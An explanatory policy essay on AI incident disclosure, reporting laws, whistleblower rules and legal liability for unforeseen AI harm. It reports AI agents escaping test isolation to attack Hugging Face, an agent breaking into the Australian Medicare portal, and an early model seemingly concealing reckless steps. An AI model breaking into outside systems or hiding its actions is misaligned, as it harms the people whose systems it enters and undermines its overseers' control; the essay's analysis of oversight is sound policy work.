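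Companies have a reason to ask for limits on themselves. If one company slows down alone, someone else releases a similar model a few months later. A common limit would remove that problem among the companies it covered, but companies in countries that didn't adopt it could still release such a model.

Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security work, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Employees still told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Limiting every company to a fixed amount of improvement each year could also serve the leading companies' interests, because it would keep them ahead. A ceiling on model capabilities until safeguards improve would restrict the leading companies first.

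The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on what goes into development, though each kind of limit has a drawback.

An input such as computing power is fairly easy to check but is an imperfect guide to danger. Suppose a law lets the computing power in the largest training runs double each year, while better methods triple what a company gets from the same amount. Models would then improve each year as if computing power had grown sixfold. A limit on capability is closer to what people care about, but nobody can reliably predict particular skills before training, so a company would often learn that it had broken the limit only after it had the model. The regulator could then only forbid the model's use or order the company to delete it.

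CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This may be the most urgent of the powers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is two years of progress in one year, and in October METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. The two figures may measure progress differently, but they are close enough that a regulator should want to know what the company will do next. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about how AI is used to build new models.

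The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt development or use almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The British AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about fourteenfold in those 18 months.

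## What must be disclosed, to whom and when

A government can stop a dangerous model only if it knows about the danger, and the developer usually finds out first. When the engineer at the translation firm discovers that the firm's model can disable power stations, the firm has to decide whether to tell anyone, and whom. The electricity regulator, the makers of the station software, other AI developers and the public all have some claim to know, but the firm shouldn't give them all the same information at the same time.

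### Four kinds of news and four audiences

A developer might disclose any of four things.

- A new capability is something the model turns out to be able to do, even if it has only done it in a test.
- An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm.
- A near miss is an event in which an AI system could have caused harm but didn't.
- The developer's own uncertainty covers what it knows it hasn't found out, such as which skills its tests were too short to measure.

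Disclosures could go to the government, affected parties (anyone whose systems, money or health the model has damaged or could damage), other developers and the public. For the translation firm, reasonable answers to what must be disclosed, to whom and when might be as follows.

| What the firm learns | Government | Makers and operators of power stations | Other developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
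| The model can disable station software | At once, in full | At once, with the method for the makers only | Soon, without the method | After the makers have fixed the flaw |
| An agent has shut down a station | At once, in full | At once, with the agent's records | Within days, with the cause | Within days, without the method |
| An agent tried to shut one down and failed | Within days | At once, because the next attempt may work | In regular summaries | In yearly totals |
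| The firm has tested only two of nine station systems | Before release | Before release | Before release | Before release, without naming the other seven |

The makers need the method because they can't repair a flaw they can't reproduce, while the operators only need to know that an update is urgent. Suppose each organisation that learns the method has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. If the firm tells five software makers, the chance of a leak is about 0.5%. If it also tells 500 station operators, the chance rises to about 40%.

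The public has little need to know the method at any stage. But if an AI agent causes a blackout, people have a strong claim to know the cause quickly, since they may depend on the same product.

Uncertainty about a system is usually the safest thing for a developer to publish, because it gives attackers little they can use. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold it, since customers may prefer a rival that sounds more certain. But publishing only test scores gives a false impression if the tests stopped early. Anthropic avoided this with Claude Mythos Preview by describing the outside testers' hacking results as a lower bound.

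Other developers need a warning because their models learn from similar text and may have the same skill. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share risk assessments, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities with one another, governments and independent experts. Developers would share details of training runs only with governments, because those details are commercially sensitive. A developer would receive other companies' warnings only if it contributed its own.

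This rule gives companies a good reason to take part, but it also withholds warnings from developers that stay out, whose customers are just as exposed. It would be better to restrict the detailed findings to contributors and send urgent warnings to everyone. The categories also overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A new technique for controlling models' behavior is a safety measure that rivals ought to adopt, but it may also be a capability that its inventor wants to keep to itself.

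### What the laws require

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have escaped containment and hacked someone, according to Fischer and Presta. Three states have laws that cover some such events, and the European Union has its AI Act.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
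| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models |

The state deadlines for reporting an incident start at different moments. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the developer 15 days from when it discovers the incident. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give it 72 hours from when it has learned enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a developer in those states can't wait until it has finished investigating. In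 all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

These duties apply only to a "critical safety incident", which the three states define in almost the same words. It means any of four events:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in "death or bodily injury".
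- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

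The definitions leave gaps. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or injury, although a government would want to know while it could still look for the thieves. The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. A developer would also have to report an agent that escapes control and breaks one person's arm, but probably not one that escapes and destroys $900 million of data.

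A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if it lacks meaningful human oversight, which leaves another gap. A $5 billion attack on the electricity grid may not count if a criminal directs the model step by step, yet misuse by human attackers was Anthropic's main reason for withholding Mythos Preview from the public. A catastrophic risk must also be foreseeable, so a company could argue that a disaster caused by a capability nobody predicted doesn't count either.

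California doesn't count the discovery of a new capability as a critical safety incident. It deals with capabilities through other duties, which fall mainly on large developers, meaning those with yearly revenue above $500 million. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A company that found a dangerous capability the day after sending its summary could therefore wait three months to report it to the state. The translation firm would probably have to disclose nothing, because the law covers only developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

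California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This discourages a developer from claiming more confidence than it has, but doesn't require it to list what it failed to test. A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Bad publicity will deter most such companies more than the fine.

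The EU's reporting duty covers "serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models. According to Fischer and Presta, the harms that count are death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

### Two breaches and the legal definitions

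Two cases from the summer of 2026 show how high these thresholds are. In one, OpenAI agents under test attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an OpenAI agent breached the Australian Medicare portal.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending at someone's request. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that runs the portal that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records".

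| Legal test | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, with death or injury | No, nobody was hurt | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the known damage was far too small | No, the known damage was far too small |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | Control arguably failed, but nobody was hurt | Control failed, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception of the developer | The tabled documents give no sign of it | Arguable, since the agents got around their isolation, but that may not amount to deceiving OpenAI or show a higher catastrophic risk |
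| "Serious incident" in the EU | Doubtful, unless any cybersecurity breach is enough | Disputed for the same reason |
| Did any law clearly require a report? | No | No |

Fischer and Presta likewise write that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force anyway.

If the Medicare agent had also deleted a file that a hospital relied on, and one patient had received the wrong dose and fallen ill, California could have treated the breach as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. OpenAI would then have had 15 days to report it, even though the agent's behaviour and the weakness in OpenAI's controls would have been almost the same. A duty that depends on injury is reasonable for deciding compensation, but it is a poor way to find out which agents are escaping control.

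OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether it had to, partly because lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It may well have been right about the report's quality. But if companies are investigated only when they report unclear cases, the next company may decide to stay silent. A clear duty to report would remove the advantage of silence, because staying silent would breach it.

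### How long the companies took

In the Medicare case, the agent broke in on 19 June, and OpenAI apparently didn't know for up to 54 days. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

Accounts of the delay differ because they start from different events. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts it at nearly three months, counting from the breach, while Fischer and Presta say that OpenAI waited a month, counting from the breach's discovery. California's deadline also starts with discovery, so a developer that seldom checks its agents' records gets more time. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to review the records of any internet-connected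 agent within, say, a week. Nobody could read billions of runs by hand, but software could at least pick out attempts to get into government websites.

OpenAI finally emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address the agency keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the portal's flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, including during the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

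A tip-off inbox for website flaws is a bad place to report that a company's AI agent has broken into a government system, because the people reading it are looking for flaws to fix. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving such reports needs the technical competence to understand them, the legal authority to respond, good security, and independence. Few website teams have all four. OpenAI should have sent separate notices to the portal's owner and the AI Safety Institute, and Australia should have published an address for notices to the institute.

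Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". On 28 September OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI also admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The state laws already allow early disclosure, since a developer can file a short report and amend it later.

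Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not attend. Kwon described changes that included immediate incident reporting. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, the consultant Des Viranna complained that these commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI had apologised in writing eight days before the hearing, though only after the prime minister complained.

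The tabled messages show Australian government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. The public still heard about it within two weeks of the email, so little harm came of this. But a government that has been careless with its own systems may want to keep a breach quiet for much longer, so the developer shouldn't need its permission to publish. A fixed period for repairs, after which either side may disclose the breach, would be fairer.

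Google waited nearly two months to disclose Gemini's attacks on three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The delay might be reasonable if the three companies had been told immediately and needed the time for repairs. It is much harder to defend if Google had no plan to publish. OpenAI did better in the Hugging Face case, when it published a technical report and let METR investigate, and Anthropic's report on its own incidents was comprehensive. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to publish and when.

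### Findings too dangerous to publish

So far the delays have mostly protected the companies, but delay sometimes protects everyone else. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, according to the statement, "have always existed".

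The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which are American encryption standards based on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

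People who find flaws in software usually practise coordinated disclosure: they tell the maker privately and publish the details only after an agreed time, such as Project Zero's 90 days. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. He told the main software makers in secret, and they all released their fixes on the same day. He planned to withhold the details for another month. The details leaked in less than two weeks, but many organisations had installed the fix by then.

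The companies followed the first steps of the same procedure by telling someone privately and giving defenders time. The remaining steps are harder to apply to a weakness in mathematics.

- No single maker can release a fix. Every bank, hospital and government office that uses the affected methods has to replace them, which may take years.
- The secret therefore has to last much longer than Kaminsky's did, while other people are likely to be looking for it. Two companies found weaknesses within a few months, and their statement acknowledges that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. If someone else has a 5% chance of finding the same weakness each month, the chance that they find it within a year is 46%.
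- Coordinated disclosure normally ends in publication, which lets other experts check the claim. Here the companies don't plan to publish the part that experts would need.

Withholding the methods is the right choice for now, because publishing them would help attackers immediately and defenders hardly at all. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. A bank with 10,000 systems to convert can't do them all at once, and the names would help it decide which to do first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that people who own bitcoin can't tell from the statement whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected. But if the names were published, every other laboratory would know where to point its models. The government could reduce the problem by naming the algorithms privately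 to organisations that run critical systems, though this would raise the risk of leaks.

### Who checks a secret claim

Outsiders have to judge the cryptography findings mostly from what officials and the companies say, and those statements are hard to fit together. The Rupture Brief describes two US government notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, signed only by the NSA, the agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

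These claims may be consistent, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that disaster is not imminent. But nobody without access to the findings can say whether a criminal could carry out an attack in a week or a government would need ten years.

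The companies' claim has some independent support. The news site The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies are also spending money to move their own systems early, which they would have little reason to do if they had made the discovery up. However, outsiders can't check that the companies made their discoveries separately, because the exact timelines are also being kept secret.

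The government that received the findings also has a conflict of interest. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that other countries haven't fixed. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years, until somebody leaked the tool it used to exploit the flaw. In 2017 other attackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers in British hospitals. This time the NSA publicly urged everyone to move to the new standards, which is good evidence that it isn't simply keeping the weakness for its own use.

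Several methods would let outsiders check more without learning the secret.

The companies could show the evidence to a few independent cryptographers who have no financial stake in either of them. Kaminsky did something like this in 2008. When two well-known researchers publicly doubted that he had found anything new, he explained the flaw to them by telephone, and they withdrew their objections. Their support was persuasive because they had started as sceptics. A panel for the 2026 findings should likewise include people who doubt the companies' claims, as well as some members from outside the United States.

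A public test might also work. An independent body could generate a new key and ask the companies to break it. Success would prove the claim without revealing the method, but it would reveal which algorithm is weak. The test also wouldn't work if the discovery makes an attack easier but still impractical.

The companies could at least publish a hash of each dated research report now. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the file. When the reports eventually become public, readers could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten them. Publishing hashes would not show today that the findings are true, but it takes almost no effort and would discourage exaggeration.

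The same problem will arise with other capabilities. If a developer announced that its model could design a new pathogen but kept the evidence secret, the public would have to decide whether to believe it. A company might exaggerate such a danger to impress investors, or play it down to avoid regulation. A government should therefore set a date for reviewing whether any secret finding should stay secret, and give that decision to people who didn't make the discovery.

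### Whether to require more reports

The agent's failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss. If OpenAI had noticed it at once and stopped the agent, the Medicare breach might never have happened. None of the three state laws clearly requires near misses to be reported. Voluntary collections don't make up for this. Kolt and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports in 2024, covers only tangible harm from systems in use.

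A better rule would require a confidential report to the government whenever an agent gets into an outsider's system without permission, seriously tries to, or escapes a supposedly isolated test. It would also cover any model that deceives its developer during real work. The present laws cover deception only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. Early versions of Mythos Preview, which occasionally seemed to conceal reckless steps, might or might not have qualified. A regulator could learn a lot from a dozen such cases across several companies, even if each seemed minor to the company concerned.

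A state could afford to review a large number of incident reports, though critics object that trivial ones would overwhelm it. Suppose developers file 10,000 reports of near misses a year, of which only 20 deserve attention. An analyst who spends three minutes on each would need 500 hours. If she correctly picks out 80% of the important reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, she sends 515 for closer study, of which only 16 matter. Spending an hour on each of those takes another 515 hours, so the whole job would occupy one person for about six months. The more serious worry is that she would reject four important reports, so the agency should keep the rejected ones and search them again when a new pattern appears. Ziosi and her co-authors count the sorting of incident reports among the design choices that California has to make early.

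Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them in court. The three states partly address this by exempting reports from their public-records laws, although officials may pass them to other parts of government. Aviation offers a stronger protection. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly bar regulators from using a company's prompt report of a near miss to fine it. It shouldn't protect a company that reports late or has already hurt someone, because the company could then avoid a penalty just by filing a report.

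The fear that reports will help attackers is justified. A file describing every way that agents have escaped from tests would be very useful to a criminal, and a government office may not be a safe place to keep it. California requires its Office of Emergency Services to restrict summaries of internal-use risk to staff with a specific need to know. A near-miss system should go further by collecting most reports without the working details, which the developer would keep until a qualified investigator asked for them. The agency could still count cases and spot patterns, but a thief who broke in would learn much less.

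### When employees know more than the government

All these duties depend on the company being honest about what it has found. If it isn't, the government may learn the truth only from an employee. California's law forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports, with reasonable cause, that the developer has violated this law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

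These protections are strong but cover few people. To qualify, an employee must be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who discovers a dangerous skill while working on something else, as the engineer at the translation firm did, may not qualify even at a frontier developer. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of the law. It may not help her if the company has broken no law, as may be the case with an unexpected capability.

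Whistleblower protections vary in the other states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says that the Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, though the bill used the same narrow definition of a covered employee. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

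The usual argument for a narrow definition is that thousands of employees with partial information would raise false alarms and spill trade secrets. This is a good reason not to protect everything an employee might say to a newspaper, but a weak one for excluding confidential reports to a government office, which can dismiss a mistaken report without anyone else hearing of it. Lawmakers could extend the protection to all employees and contractors who report serious capabilities or near misses in good faith, even if no law was broken, while keeping the list of recipients short.

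California's AI law protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority and to certain people inside the company. That list should also include the people in danger, or at least their governments. Suppose a member of OpenAI's security team had told Services Australia about the Medicare breach on 13 August, four weeks before the company did. OpenAI later said it should have given that warning sooner, but the California law might not have protected her for giving it, because the breach probably involved no catastrophic risk or violation of that law, and an Australian agency isn't on the list.

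## Foreseeability and legal responsibility

Reporting rules can help a government prevent accidents, but they don't compensate the people hurt in them. Suppose the translation firm's model disables a power station while translating a customer's manual into Portuguese, before the engineer has noticed that it can. A woman at home dies when her ventilator stops, and her family asks who is responsible. The firm replies that nobody there wanted the model to have this skill or knew that it did.

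### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is responsible. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave and being able to choose otherwise.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on what its makers put into it.
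3. Its makers and operators therefore can't predict or control everything it does, even in principle.
4. The machine can't bear the responsibility itself.
5. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society had to either accept this gap or stop using such machines, and that stopping was unrealistic. He wrote long before large language models, but his second and third steps describe them well.

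The usual argument for holding developers responsible for unforeseen harm is that a developer can be responsible for choosing to build and sell a model that might do serious harm, even if it couldn't foresee the particular act. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger in his garden can't predict which visitor it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite because he chose to keep the animal. This argument works only if the developer had some reason to expect danger. It is convincing for a company that sells agents with strong hacking skills, and much less so for a student whose recipe chatbot unexpectedly damages a hospital.

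Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on people's choices. A society can decide in advance who will answer for a machine, and it can ban machines that nobody will answer for.

Liability law has never required the kind of control that Matthias describes. Employers, for example, pay for accidents their staff cause at work, including ones no manager could have prevented. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that a narrower gap remains, because people often want someone to blame as well as someone to pay. If the firm took every reasonable precaution, there will be no one who deserves punishment. A victim's family may find that hard to accept, but it is no reason to deny them compensation.

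Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the change as shifting accountability to whoever built, modified or deployed the system. But the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the translation firm could argue that nobody could have known the model would do this.

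### What a defendant has to foresee

That second defence matters most in negligence law, which requires people to pay compensation if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. A California Legislature analysis summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". Reasonable care covers only dangers that a sensible person would have foreseen.

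Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it came about. In Edinburgh in 1958, post office workers left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an unexpected explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the post office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them.

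A defendant is usually not liable for a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. In 1951 a ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour, and sparks from welding set it alight. The wharf's owners sued, and in 1961 the judges accepted evidence that nobody could reasonably have known such oil would burn on water. It was foreseeable that the oil would foul the wharf, but not that it would burn it down, so the owners lost. Then the owners of two damaged ships sued over the same fire, with different evidence. In 1966 the judges found that a competent engineer would have seen a small risk of fire, and that this was enough to make the defendant liable because preventing the spill would have cost almost nothing.

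The two Sydney judgments suggest how courts might treat unlikely AI disasters. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand put the reasoning as a formula, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 billion blackout, the expected loss is $500,000. By this formula, a developer that skips a $50,000 test for that risk has been careless, even though the blackout was unlikely.

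Much then depends on how the parties describe the harm. The family's lawyer would say that damage to industrial equipment is foreseeable when a firm sells software that translates industrial manuals. The firm's lawyer would say that a mistranslated valve setting was foreseeable but an attack on a power station was not. The case would be close, but it would be much easier to decide if the blackout came the day after the engineer's discovery, since by then the firm would have known about the skill.

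The Hugging Face attack is an easier case. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and the agents lacked the safeguards of its public models. If the isolation failed, the obvious kind of harm was that the agents would break into outside computers. The boy's case suggests that it doesn't matter whether anyone foresaw the agents' message board.

### Whether honesty should count against a developer

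Frontier developers often say publicly that their models may surprise them. Critics argue that a company can't predict surprises and later call one unforeseeable. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, makes a version of this argument by pointing out that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

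A warning about a specific danger is strong evidence that a company could have foreseen the harm. A company's statement that something unexpected may happen is weak evidence, because it doesn't identify any kind of harm or suggest a precaution. If such a general statement were enough, every harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability.

Companies reply that using their warnings against them will lead them to stay silent. This worry is somewhat exaggerated for public warnings, because negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, not only on what the company admitted. A company therefore gains little by staying silent about a risk the whole field is discussing, such as agents that hack.

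Internal records are a bigger problem because the other side in a lawsuit can demand them, and an email in which an employee wrote "we think it might be able to do this" could be the most damaging evidence in the case. Managers may then tell staff to discuss such suspicions only by telephone, or not to investigate them. American evidence law already addresses a similar problem. If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. A similar rule could keep a developer's general warnings and prompt near-miss reports from being used to prove negligence. It shouldn't cover a specific finding that the company ignored, because a company that ignores such a finding deserves to lose the lawsuit.

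### Strict liability and defects nobody could find

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. A company that uses explosives to clear a building site usually pays for a neighbour's cracked walls even if its engineers did everything properly. In product liability, the victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies this approach to software, including AI systems, that goes on the market after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. According to the explanatory notes that precede the articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected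 behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a warning that a model may surprise its users is no defence.

The directive also helps victims who can't explain how a model works. A court will presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. It can also presume one if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

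But a manufacturer has a defence if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This could excuse many harms from undetected capabilities, though two features make the defence narrower than it sounds.

The standard is objective, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance or on what its competitors do. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the older directive, that the most advanced accessible knowledge counts. Suppose a developer stops a test at 2.5 million tokens, and a dangerous skill appears at 50 million. If published research had already shown that longer runs reveal such skills, the developer would have trouble calling the defect undiscoverable. Under the new directive, the relevant period also includes the time the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers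 may therefore have to keep up with new testing methods after release.

A known danger may also defeat the defence even if nobody can tell which products have it. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. The blood authorities knew that some donated blood carried the virus but could not identify the infected bags. The judge held them liable because the risk was known and the defence covers only unknown risks. A German court had reached a similar result in 1995 over an exploding mineral-water bottle. Developers know that a new model may have a dangerous skill their tests missed, so victims can argue that each model is like a bag of blood that might be infected. The comparison is imperfect because doctors knew what hepatitis C was, while a developer may not know what kind of skill to look for. It fits a recognised danger such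 as hacking much better than one nobody has identified.

Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg didn't allow producers to use the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. Spain excluded the defence for food and medicines, and France excluded it for products made from the human body. Most other member states allowed it generally. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, the new directive still lets member states impose liability for undiscoverable defects. A family in Helsinki could therefore have a stronger case than one in Rome over the same failure of the same model.

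The directive also leaves out many victims. It compensates people for death and injury. It also covers damage to their property, unless they use it only for work, and to their data, unless they use it for work at all. The ventilator patient's family could claim, and so could a neighbour whose refrigerator was ruined, but a bakery couldn't claim for lost sales, and Hugging Face couldn't claim because it is a company. A developer also has a defence if it never put the product on the European market or into service there, which would usually protect a developer that uses a model only inside its American offices.

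### The suits over Hugging Face

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

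Despite that language, Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that a community shares. These grounds let the state act without finding a victim who wants to sue, and ask a judge to change OpenAI's practices before anyone is seriously hurt. Foreseeability still matters because it supports the claim that OpenAI knowingly endangered the public. In California's lead paint case, which ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019, the state had to show that the manufacturers knew about the hazard they were promoting.

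Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counts each person the company misled as a separate violation. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and court orders to stop them, which could cost OpenAI far more.

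In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but if every lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it. Following common practice can also still be negligent. In 1932 Learned Hand held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though most tugs at the time carried none.

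Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST relies on California's law against computer crime and cites the state's ban on defendants blaming autonomous AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST wants court orders against unauthorised access rather than damages, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

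The case may depend on whether LASST can sue. It has to show that it lost money or property, and says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that diverted staff time can be enough in some circumstances, so the claim isn't hopeless. But Hugging Face would be a much more natural plaintiff. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. One could be that a platform for sharing AI models doesn't want to fight a leading AI company in court. If victims don't sue because they depend on the companies that harm them, liability does little to discourage carelessness.

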